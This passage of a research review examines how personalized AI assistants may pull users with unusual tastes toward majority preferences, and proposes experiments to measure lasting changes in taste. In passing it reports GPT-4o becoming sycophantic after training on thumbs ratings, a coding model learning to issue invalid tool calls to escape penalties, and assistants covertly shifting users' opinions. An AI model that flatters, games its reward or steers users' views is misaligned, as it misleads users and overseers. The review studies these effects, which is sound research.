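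### Similar accuracy in large and small groups

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) got better results with a model that writes out its reasoning. It reads some of a user's past choices, describes what she probably wants from the current answer, turns the description into weighted criteria and scores both answers. Unlike a fixed set of weights, the description can change with the topic. On a version of PRISM filtered for users suited to personalization, the smaller of their two models got 65.3%, compared with 63.3% for an unpersonalized model trained on PRISM and 57% to 58% for GPO and VPL.

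In another test, the model scored answers using the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own, and accuracy fell to 57.7%. This suggests that a user's own history contains information that even similar people's histories don't, which supports the idea that simpler methods miss a real signal. Adding eight similar users to 16 scorings based on the user's own history raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.1%, but adding 16 similar users lowered it to 64.6%.

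To check whether the model was less accurate for small groups, Zhang and colleagues clustered its descriptions of users into persona groups, which contained between 18 and 930 comparisons each. Average accuracy was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every comparison did. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups, but it was not generally higher in large ones. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't overfit to majority personas.

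The two teams sorted users differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the opposite. A small persona group contains people with an uncommon description, who may still choose the same answers as everyone else. If the model wrongly describes Ruth as someone who enjoys warmth, she is counted in a large group, whose average hides the model's errors on her. The result is reassuring about rare personas, but it isn't a test of how the model treats people who regularly disagree with the majority.

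### Splitting comparisons by agreement with the majority

A more direct test sorts comparisons instead of users. Xu and colleagues did something close to this with survey answers, reporting accuracy separately for contested questions. A two-sided question counted as contested if at least about 29% of people held the less common view. They also calculated the net gain from personalization across answers that matched the majority and answers that didn't. Their method, which turns a person's answers into a profile that steers a language model, had the largest net gain on both surveys where they report it. Putting the person's answers directly in the prompt produced a net loss.

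A team can adapt this for an assistant as follows.

1. Show the same set of answer pairs to many users and keep their choices out of training. The pairs should cover a wide range of styles, so that Ruth sometimes gets to choose a terse answer over a warm one.
2. Find the majority's choice on each pair, leaving out the user under test. Divide her comparisons into those where she agrees with the majority and those where she disagrees.
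3. Calculate the model's error rate on each part. One user will have too few disagreements to say much, so pool users with similar support rates.
4. Repeat with the personal term set to zero, and then with another user's term. For a model without a separate personal term, use the average user's vector instead of zero.

If setting the personal term to zero barely changes the errors, the model is giving everyone the population's answer. If the personal term helps, including it should reduce errors in cases where users disagree with the majority by more than it increases errors in cases where they agree.

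The raw gap between the two error rates can mislead, because careless clicks make up a larger share of disagreements with the majority than of agreements. Suppose Ruth's taste differs from the majority's on 30% of pairs, and she clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. Her clicks will then disagree with the majority on 34% of pairs, and about a fifth of those disagreements will be mistakes. A model that fits her taste exactly will be scored as wrong on those mistakes. The problem is worse for more typical users. If someone's taste differs on only 5% of pairs and she misclicks as often as Ruth, a model that fits her taste exactly will be scored as wrong on 67% of her disagreements.

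The team can solve most of this problem by asking Ruth twice. They show her the same pairs a few weeks later with the order reversed, sort the pairs by her first answer, and score the model against her second. The table shows the error rates expected from Ruth's numbers.

| What the model predicts | One answer: she agrees | One answer: she disagrees | Asked twice: she agrees | Asked twice: she disagrees |
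|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true taste | 5% | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| The majority's choice on half the pairs where her taste differs | 2% | 60% | 12% | 42% |
| The majority's choice every time | 0% | 100% | 14% | 74% |
| A random guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the team asks the user about each pair twice, a perfect model will have the same error rate on both parts, while a pull toward the majority will create a gap between the two rates. This assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she misreads a pair the same way both times, the error will look like a preference.

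Low accuracy alone can't show whether a model pulls a user toward the majority. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will get 66% of Ruth's choices right. A perfect model will also score 66% on someone who shares the majority's taste but clicks the wrong answer 34% of the time. A model that guesses at random serves Ruth worse than either, but it doesn't pull her toward anyone.

A system can predict a user's choices accurately and still pull her toward the majority. In the one-dimensional model, Ruth is at 2 and the system may place her at 1.4. If she always picks the answer closer to her taste, the system will predict her choices correctly except on pairs whose midpoint lies between 1.4 and 2. It will correctly predict that she prefers a terse answer to a warm one, but write answers that are less terse than she wants. The test set therefore needs some pairs near her position,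 such as a blunt answer against a very blunt one.

Users of a running assistant rarely see the same pairs, so a team may use the population term's prediction in place of the majority's choice. With the personal term set to zero, the model is then, by construction, right whenever the user agrees with that prediction and wrong whenever the user disagrees. The only informative results are how many disagreements the model gets right, and how many agreements it gets wrong, once the personal term is added.

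### Following the gap as her data grow

The team should then refit Ruth's personal term with 5, 20, 50 and 200 of her comparisons, testing each fit on the same held-out pairs. If ordinary shrinkage causes the gap, the gap should close as more of her comparisons are added. If it closes very slowly, that suggests the penalty is too strong or most of her comparisons are uninformative.

If the gap remains, the team can train a specialist model on users who disagree with the majority in similar ways, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the specialist predicts these users well, their choices contain a usable pattern that the main model isn't learning. Adding shared rules or allowing negative weights may then help. If the specialist also predicts them poorly, the users may be inconsistent or have less in common than the team thought.

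The gap can also close because Ruth has become easier to predict. The team can check this by keeping her earliest answers and scoring each later version of the model on them too. If errors fall on her recent answers but rise on her early ones, her choices have changed. The team would need a comparison group to tell whether the assistant caused the change.

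## Testing whether the assistant changes what people choose

A personalized model can be wrong about Ruth without affecting her. The loop continues only if the wrong estimate changes what she sees or gets, and she then moves toward that estimate. Several studies show that assistants offer and pick different things from what people choose for themselves. Others show that people move toward an assistant's suggestions while using it. There is much less evidence on whether the change lasts after they stop using the assistant, or whether people with unusual tastes move further than others.

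### What an agent picks for someone

In a study of 1,000 Facebook users, Matz and colleagues rated the choice of a page as more distinctive the fewer people followed it. In their data, 12,353 users followed Eminem and 69 followed Edith Piaf, so an agent that picks Piaf makes the more distinctive choice. The personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages she followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from her status updates.

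In a second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues (150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts), making 12,097 choices in all. Agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number of items from the same catalogues. The personalized agent had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history, and the generic agent had no information about the person.

The table shows how far each agent's picks were from the baseline, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more distinctive or more varied.

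| Measure | Facebook, generic | Facebook, personalized | Catalogues, generic | Catalogues, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of categories | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | No difference |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Psychological variety means how much the typical personality of followers differs from page to page for Facebook pages, and how much the items' descriptions differ for the catalogues.

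The baselines help explain why the personalized agent was less distinctive than the baseline in one study and more distinctive in the other. On Facebook, the baseline was a random pick between two pages the user already followed, so the agents could only over-represent the more popular of the user's existing interests. The researchers also excluded pages with fewer than 50 followers, which removed the rarest interests. These restrictions probably kept the effects small.

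The baseline in the catalogue study was people's own picks. People favoured well-known titles, and their picks were 0.98 standard deviations less distinctive than random ones. The personalized agent's picks were more distinctive than people's but still leaned slightly toward popular items.

An agent can raise the average without giving unusual people what they want. Suppose Ruth likes obscure documentaries and Ann likes blockbusters. Giving both of them moderately obscure films could raise the average while suiting neither. Matz and colleagues tested whether people who made more distinctive choices also got more distinctive picks from their agents, and for most personalized agents, they mostly did not.

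The exception was an agent that saw the person's own choices in the same catalogue, particularly when it picked all its items at once. Its picks tracked how unusual each person was much better, although on average they were slightly more mainstream than people's own, by 0.20 standard deviations. The agent had to choose from items the person had passed over, which may explain some of that gap. A team should check both how distinctive an agent's picks are on average and whether they preserve differences between users.

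The researchers also had agents pick one item at a time. For agents that saw the person's own choices, they added each pick to that list before the next one, so the agent's own picks counted as evidence of the person's taste. With this method, category variety fell by a further 1.33 standard deviations for the agent that relied only on those choices. It also fell by 0.95 standard deviations for the generic agent, which kept no such list, so feeding picks back can't fully explain the drop.

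Neither study shows that people changed, because nobody experienced the results of an agent's picks. The catalogue study did include a small test of whether people follow a recommended order. Some participants saw the items in random order, some in an order ChatGPT generated for a general audience, and some in an order personalized to them. Their choices barely differed, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalized orders.

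This influence is weaker than Chaney and colleagues assumed in their simulation, where users strongly favoured the top of the list. But participants had a reason to look further down, because they could browse all 150 items and had to choose at least ten. Ruth, by contrast, usually gets one answer when she asks an assistant a question.

### Leaving options out of the answer

An assistant that only gives advice can still affect a user's choices by leaving options out. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tests this with a framework called PRISK. The researchers combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended questions and pooled the answers into a list of about 20 options per question. They then marked which options would be useful to each persona and tested 13 language models by counting how many of the useful options they mentioned.

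Suppose 16 ways of earning extra money would be useful to Ruth. At the average rate for the 13 models, an assistant that has no information about her would list 13 of the 16 (81%). With a profile and memories of past conversations, it would list about six (40%). The average was 43% with the profile alone and 55% with memories alone. Every model listed fewer useful options when it had personal information.

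The size of the effect is uncertain. A regression in the same paper estimates the effect of the profile at 0.055 and that of memories at 0.025. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, these are about 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 38 points from the profile alone.

The omissions also followed stereotypes. On a question about extra income, models steered personas aged 22 or under toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and female personas toward crafts and photography. They tended to leave out consulting for personas in poor health. This pulls users toward what the model associates with their group, which may not be what most people want. In the one-dimensional model, this is like a prior with several centres, which can split the population into groups.

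The test shows that personal information can narrow what a user sees before she has expressed any view about the options, though a shorter list may also be easier to use. No real users made choices in the test. A language model judged which options were useful, and human annotators agreed with it in 84% of the cases they checked.

Users do not reliably prefer answers that draw on their personal information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to their memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, with the rest tied. When the model was told to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automated judges chose the answers with memory much more often than users did,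 so a team that relies on them could overestimate how well its personalization works.

Personalization can also change every user's answers in the same direction. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen personas. The models generally became more emotionally validating and hedged more. Since the personas were random, the models were not responding to people who had asked for extra warmth, and Ruth might get it too. The effect on agreement depended on the setting. Models giving personal advice questioned users' assumptions more, while models in debates became more open to the user's position. A model that gives way in a debate is moving toward the user's position, so this should not count as evidence of movement toward the majority's.

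### Following suggestions

People often go along with what a system shows them. Rating experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues found this for predicted ratings of television programmes, which have no right answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured how often people change their answers in a task that does have a right answer. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of cases when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. The AI was biased, and using it increased participants' own bias. It made sense for participants to defer, since the AI might have been better at counting sad faces, but Ruth has less reason to defer to an assistant about whether she likes terse answers.

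*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. In the study, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

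Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. Their writing shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, and their opinions, surveyed later in the session, shifted by about 0.2. For example, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The writing and survey measures use different scales, but behaviour seems to have moved further than opinion, as we would expect from the distinction between Ruth's behaviour and her taste.

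Convenience explains part of the shift in writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds shifted almost twice as much as those who took four to six minutes, but the slower writers still shifted. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

People whose views differed from the assistant's accepted fewer suggestions, which should slow the loop for someone like Ruth. Still, only 30% of them noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument, so a team can't rule out influence by asking users whether they feel influenced.

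The assistant in the experiment pushed people much harder than one that merely underestimates how unusual Ruth is. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Jakesch and colleagues also didn't ask people about their earlier opinions until after the task, when the assistant had affected their answers. The experiment therefore can't reliably show whether people who started further from the assistant's view moved more.

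*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up, reports a similar result from two experiments with 2,582 people, whose stated attitudes converged on the assistant's position. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026, and its topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reports that warning participants about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

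One reason may be that suggestions change how people come up with ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an AI shift from recalling ideas to evaluating and developing the ones on the screen. If Ruth starts from a warm draft, she may make it less warm without considering the blunt one she would have written herself. Longer suggestions may have more influence than single words, according to earlier research summarized in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). That matters for chat assistants, which usually write the whole answer.

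### Writing that becomes more alike

If an assistant influences what people choose and gives everyone similar suggestions, their choices become more alike. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers of short stories received ideas from a language model. Access to these ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another.

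de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but consistent effect in this direction. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts it at about a third of a standard deviation. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It also appeared, more weakly, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

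These studies compare people who used AI with people who worked alone. They show what happens when many people use similar models, but not whether fitting an assistant to each user would remove the effect or make it worse.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) is closer to Ruth's problem. It found that suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. Users whose usual style differs from the model's default have to change more to match it. But a change in what people write with AI suggestions is a change in behaviour, and they may still prefer their own style.

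*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that models favour common patterns in their training data, and that these patterns over-represent English-speaking and wealthier populations. An assistant's default style may therefore differ from that of most of its own users. A team should find out where this default comes from before using the average user as the reference point.

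Sourati and colleagues also argue that people absorb the models' style and pass it on in their own writing. They cite falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific papers. This could mean that people now write differently, or that more of the text comes directly from a model. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes the published version as an opinion paper. The full feedback loop is part of the paper's argument, but Sourati and colleagues did not measure it.

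### After the assistant is gone

To find out whether taste has changed, researchers have to remove the assistant and see what people do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with 61 students in *When ChatGPT is gone*. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days. All the students worked without ChatGPT on the day before those five days, the day after them, and day 30.

ChatGPT improved the students' ideas while they were using it, but the improvement largely disappeared once they worked alone. Their ideas were still more alike than the control group's. On day 30, when students listed uses for a sponge, the average similarity between answers was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the control group, where 1 means identical in meaning. The groups had started at 0.35 and 0.36, respectively.

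This is the most direct evidence here of lasting convergence, but it is fragile. The day-30 result comes from one short task. Each student's ideas enter many comparisons, so a few students with similar ideas could produce much of the gap between the groups. The control group's similarity also fell by 0.03 over the month, perhaps because the sponge task differed from the first day's task, so we can learn much about ChatGPT's effect only by comparing the groups on the same day. The study also used one general-purpose assistant, so it doesn't test personalization.

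Other evidence suggests that convergence can continue after people stop using a model. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which people first worked with or without a language model and then all worked without one. The paper concludes that similarity can persist when the model has given people a strategy for thinking about the task. The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer also found some carry-over to later tasks, but they call this evidence preliminary because few of the studies they analyzed tested it.

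*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which medical trainees reproduced an AI's systematic bias when they later made decisions without it. In another study it reviews, a personalized AI conversation reduced people's misconceptions about psychology, and the benefit lasted at least two months. Both studies concern beliefs that can be right or wrong, and tastes may not change in the same way.

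Some influence fades. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, many participants who followed an adviser's recommendation later returned to their original moral position, especially when the adviser was human. If Ruth's preference for blunt criticism is similarly well established, it may return quickly.

Most experiments that remove an assistant measure skill, and their results vary. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved fraction problems with GPT-5, which hurt their performance on three more problems they did alone. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and some of the gains from AI carried over to questions immediately after the task. In *Borrowed or kept?*, the result depended on how people used the AI. Participants told to adopt its output reasoned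 worse 20 minutes later than people who had never used it, but those who had to take a position first did not.

These experiments can't show whether tastes change, but they are a useful guide to designing one that could. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that performing worse without a tool doesn't prove that a person has changed, since she may simply miss the tool. The same applies to preferences. If Ruth writes longer emails after losing her assistant, she may still prefer short ones but lack the time to edit them.

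### An experiment on lasting changes in taste

To settle whether an assistant changes what unusual people want, researchers would have to measure those people's tastes beforehand, randomly assign them to different assistants, and test them weeks later without any assistant.

The first measurement has to come before any exposure to the assistant. Participants choose between answers that range from very warm to very blunt, and from long to short, without knowing who or what wrote them. They need to do this many times, because single choices are unreliable. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, they made the same choice only 68% of the time, as we would expect if each choice matched the person's real preference about 80% of the time.

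Suppose 10% of people really prefer blunt answers, and everyone mistakenly chooses the answer they like less 20% of the time. Among people who choose the blunt answer in a single comparison, only 31% will really prefer it. The rest will be typical users who chose it by mistake. If researchers instead use nine comparisons and count anyone who chooses the blunt answer at least five times, 85% of the people they count will really prefer it.

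The researchers then randomly divide participants into three groups, making sure that each contains plenty of unusual people:

- One group uses an assistant with the style most people prefer, which doesn't adapt to the individual.
- Another uses an assistant fitted to each person's first set of choices, which the researchers don't retrain during the experiment.
- The third does the same tasks without an assistant.

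The fitted assistant needs a blind test first, since Eldagla and colleagues found that personal terms can contain almost no information about the user. If people don't prefer their own version to someone else's, the first two groups are effectively using the same assistant.

An experiment of roughly this size is feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Of those who used an AI, 84% completed all 12 sessions. But the group without AI had no tasks between the first and last surveys, so comparing it with the AI groups mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of spending 12 sessions on the task. Giving everyone the same tasks avoids this problem.

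After three months of use, the researchers remove the assistants and test everyone immediately, then again after four and twelve weeks. Participants make the same kind of comparison as before, but with new questions. They also write something themselves, such as comments on a friend's business plan, which shows whether any change extends beyond the answers they like to receive.

The group without an assistant is essential because unusual people will seem to become more typical even if their tastes don't change. Some of those who scored far from the mean at the start did so by chance, and their next scores will usually be closer to it. If 70% of the variance in scores reflects real differences in taste, people who first score 2 points above the mean will have true scores that average 1.4 points above it.

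The table shows the results researchers should expect from these people if each person's taste moves a tenth of the way toward the assistant each month, as in the earlier example. The majority-style assistant stays at zero, and the fitted one is assumed to match each person's real taste.

| Group | First score | Real taste at the start | Score after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
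| Fitted assistant | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Majority-style assistant | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.02 |

Researchers who studied only the last group would conclude that unusual people had lost about half their distance from the average. Comparing that group with the others shows that the real loss is 27%. The main analysis should therefore compare how strongly first scores predict later ones in each group, using everyone's data rather than a cut-off for who counts as unusual.

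A simple calculation suggests that, with the same reliability, the researchers would need about 220 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 27% loss, and about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting a 10% loss. Asking each person more questions could be cheaper than recruiting more people. If the extra questions raised the share of variance due to real differences in taste to 90%, about 370 people per group would be enough to detect the 10% loss.

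Dropout could hide the effect or create a false one. If the people who most dislike the majority's style quit, those who remain may be the ones who adapted most easily. The researchers should also test people who stop using the assistant, and compare dropout by group and by first score.

As with a pause in personalization, if unusual people return to their old choices as soon as the assistant is removed, only their behaviour had changed. A slow return suggests that their tastes had changed too. If people in both assistant groups move equally far toward the average, the cause is probably something the two assistants share rather than the majority's style.

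A company could run a smaller version on its own service, but it should recruit new users, since existing ones may already have changed.

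## Tracing changed behaviour back into the training data

An assistant that changes what Ruth chooses creates a feedback loop only if the system records those choices and learns from them as her own. Developers' documentation confirms that several products learn from their users, but most of it concerns models that everyone shares. Written memory is the only mechanism that clearly uses a person's behaviour to shape what the assistant later tells that same person.

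### Six routes from the user to the model

The table shows how soon each kind of record can affect later answers and what a team can't recover unless it logs what the user saw.

| Route | Earliest effect | Whose answers change | Lost without a log of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between drafts | Next model update | Everyone's, or hers if she has a personal reward model | The rejected draft, and which styles were missing |
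| Thumbs ratings | Next model update | Everyone's | Whether other answers were on offer |
| Edits | A few hours | Everyone's | Which words the model wrote first |
| Follow-up requests | The next reply | Hers, then possibly everyone's | Which answer she was correcting |
| Written memory | The next conversation | Hers | Whether a note describes a request or something she put up with |
| Retraining on conversations | Weeks or months | Everyone's | Which model version shaped her messages |

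OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but the update also made several other changes. The incident shows that users' ratings can influence training and change the assistant for everyone, but not that earlier answers had changed what users rated highly, which the loop also requires.

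When OpenAI tries out a new version on a small number of users, it also looks at which side-by-side answers they choose. The April version did well in these trials. A version that most testers like can pass them even if it serves Ruth worse.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company trains on the chats of users who allow it, and stores rated conversations for up to five years. Anthropic removes the user's ID from this feedback before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects the user's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from checking later whether a thumbs-up came after months of warm answers.

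Edits can reach the model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns programmers' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases a new shared version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Both figures could also improve if users became less demanding.

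Leaving examples out of the training data can also change a model's behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward. A chat assistant could learn something similar from missing feedback. If an answer makes a user give up asking for what they want, and the system records nothing, training will not count that answer as a failure.

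### Learning from follow-up requests

A request such as "shorter, please" contains more information than a rating, and developers can train on it directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The paper's method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how probable each word of its original answer is. Training then discourages the words that became less probable and encourages those that became more probable.

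Training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 real conversations raised its win rate on a standard test of chat quality from 49.3% to 51.9%. The researchers used the same method to adapt models to individual simulated users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains models on ordinary conversations, and connects a user's long-term history to what she wants at a particular moment.

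The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues learns only from people who reply. The researchers left out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in their source data because those had no follow-up. Once Ruth stops typing "shorter, please", the method would leave out most of her conversations for the same reason.

The data set also lacks the probabilities that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave to each word when they wrote the original answers. An unbiased update would require these probabilities, so the researchers used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased.

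Another method keeps each person's feedback separate. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's internal state differs between its first reply and its reply after a follow-up. The method averages these differences over a user's conversations and adds the result to the model's internal state when it answers that user's next question. Averaging is necessary because a single follow-up might correct a fact or move on to another part of the task. In tests with 40 simulated users, a language model acting as judge preferred the adjusted answers. Their rating rose by about 240 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons.

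This signal could disappear if the adjustment works, because Ruth would no longer need to ask for shorter answers. If the team then recalculated the adjustment from recent conversations alone, it would find almost no difference between first and later replies, and the assistant would drift back toward its default. To avoid this, the team has to log which adjustment was active in each conversation.

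Feedback from many users can also train a fixed set of styles. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes training styles for a warm or impersonal tone and for concise or thorough answers, chosen because these preferences recurred in a survey. A language model wrote the critiques used as feedback. A separate classifier picks styles for each request, and uses the unmodified model if no style scores high enough. Ruth could get concise, impersonal answers this way, but there is no style for open disagreement, so the classifier could never select one, whatever she told it.

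### What a choice between two drafts can't record

Suppose a service can write warm lists, warm paragraphs and terse arguments. Ruth and Ann value them as follows on the Bradley–Terry scale.

| User | Warm list | Warm paragraph | Terse argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann | 0 | 1 | −4 |

The service only asks the two women to choose between a list and a paragraph. Both pick the paragraph 73% of the time, so their records look the same apart from chance. More comparisons of this kind would make the 73% estimate more precise but provide no information about terse arguments, so the model's score for those would still come from the prior. A model with shared features might infer a taste for brevity because the paragraphs are shorter, but it would infer this about both women.

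If the service logs only the draft Ruth chose, she appears to have asked for warm paragraphs. Logging both drafts at least lets an analyst see that the service never tested a terse argument. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) make the same point about films in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. A viewing history shows which films people preferred among those they were offered, but not how much they like each film on an absolute scale.

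They also explain why old logs are a poor test of a new system. Users can react only to what the old system showed them, so a replacement can score well by resembling it. In their experiments, a very small minority of heavily promoted items could hide or reverse a trend that held for the majority of interactions. A terser assistant could therefore lose to a warm one on Ruth's old logs even if she would prefer the terser one. Reweighting the logs could correct for this, but it requires knowing how likely the old system was to show each option. Teams that didn't log those probabilities have to use noisy estimates.

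### Written memory as a fast loop

Written memory needs no retraining, so it can affect Ruth's answers quickly. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains that Claude saves topics during a chat and can use them in the next one. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the system continually updates.

Stored notes can strongly affect answers. *Recalling Too Well* tested three memory systems and found that they led models to apply irrelevant stored preferences to creative tasks. The results matched those preferences 87% to 91% of the time, against 47% to 55% when the model had the ordinary chat history instead. On scientific questions, memory also made models two to four times as likely to give in to a user's mistaken view. Over-reliance on a correct note that Ruth likes blunt criticism could narrow the answers she gets without making them more typical, but over-reliance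 on a note describing the warm answers she accepted pulls her toward the majority.

ChatGPT users can correct some of this by editing the summary. ChatGPT may also list the sources behind a personalized answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. A developer who wants to trace an answer therefore needs a fuller internal log.

Such notes may also end up in training data. If developers treated them as descriptions of users, they could train the next version of the assistant on guesses made by the previous one.

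### When an echo counts as new evidence

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues model mathematically what happens when people and an AI learn from each other. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement and combines all her measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result.

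Two weights describe how much the AI and each person trust each other. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ1, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ2. A weight of 1 leaves the stated confidence unchanged, while a weight of 0.1 cuts it to a tenth.

People count the same evidence twice. The AI's estimate already includes what a user told it, but she treats the estimate as independent support for her view and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to all its users, including her.

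Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies the echoed confidence by (N − 1)·λ1·λ2. If this product is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements keep arriving at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh later evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the true value. If the product is 1 or less, the group always reaches the true value eventually. With 100 people, the product is exactly 1 if both weights are 0.1, and 4 if both are 0.2. In numerical simulations, the group found the true value when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

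This threshold doesn't transfer easily to Ruth's problem, because the model is about a fact that is the same for everybody. People should agree about such a fact, and they also end up agreeing when the product is below 1. Less diversity could therefore mean either that people have locked in an error or that they have learned something. Tastes have no common right answer, so moving Ruth to the majority's position is a mistake however much anyone trusts the AI.

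The result also depends on the double counting. If the AI discounted the parts of Ruth's view that came from its own earlier statements, the echo would weaken. A developer could attempt this only by logging her exposure to those statements, not just her final view. The one-dimensional model has no such runaway growth because each update uses a fixed amount of data, so echoed choices don't make the system more certain.

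The threshold seems easy to cross when millions of people share one assistant, but the researchers point out that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows. Fact-checking and other sources of information also work against lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues' formula suggests that personalization helps considerably, although they argue that it only creates smaller echo chambers. With a single user, N is 2, so λ1·λ2 has to exceed 1, which means at least one side must give the other's view more than its face value. This is a much stronger condition than the one for 100 people, where two weights just above 0.1 are enough. A system designed to agree with Ruth might still meet it.

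The model would also lock in different opinions, because it would repeat Ruth's own early opinions to her with growing confidence. Nothing in that process favours the majority. The pull toward the majority comes from what personalized models share, mainly the population prior, so a real system could both lock in a user's early opinions and pull her toward the majority.

### A hundred agents and one authority

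Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, as well as an authority they consulted. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and issued a combined statement, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

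On all four questions, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier from the US Supreme Court, for example, started in two camps with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had clustered around 0.9.

The simulation shows that views can converge when an authority repeats a group's opinions back to it, but it is weaker evidence about what causes this. Agents who simply averaged their views would have converged near 0.5, so the language model's own leanings or style of argument probably helped push them to 0.9. The same model played every role, and the agents received no new evidence about the questions. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence.

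### What changed when new GPT versions arrived

The researchers looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a data set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through an independent website over about a year. They extracted the ideas in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, is 1 if ideas drawn at random are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They focused on the 2.5% of ideas most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

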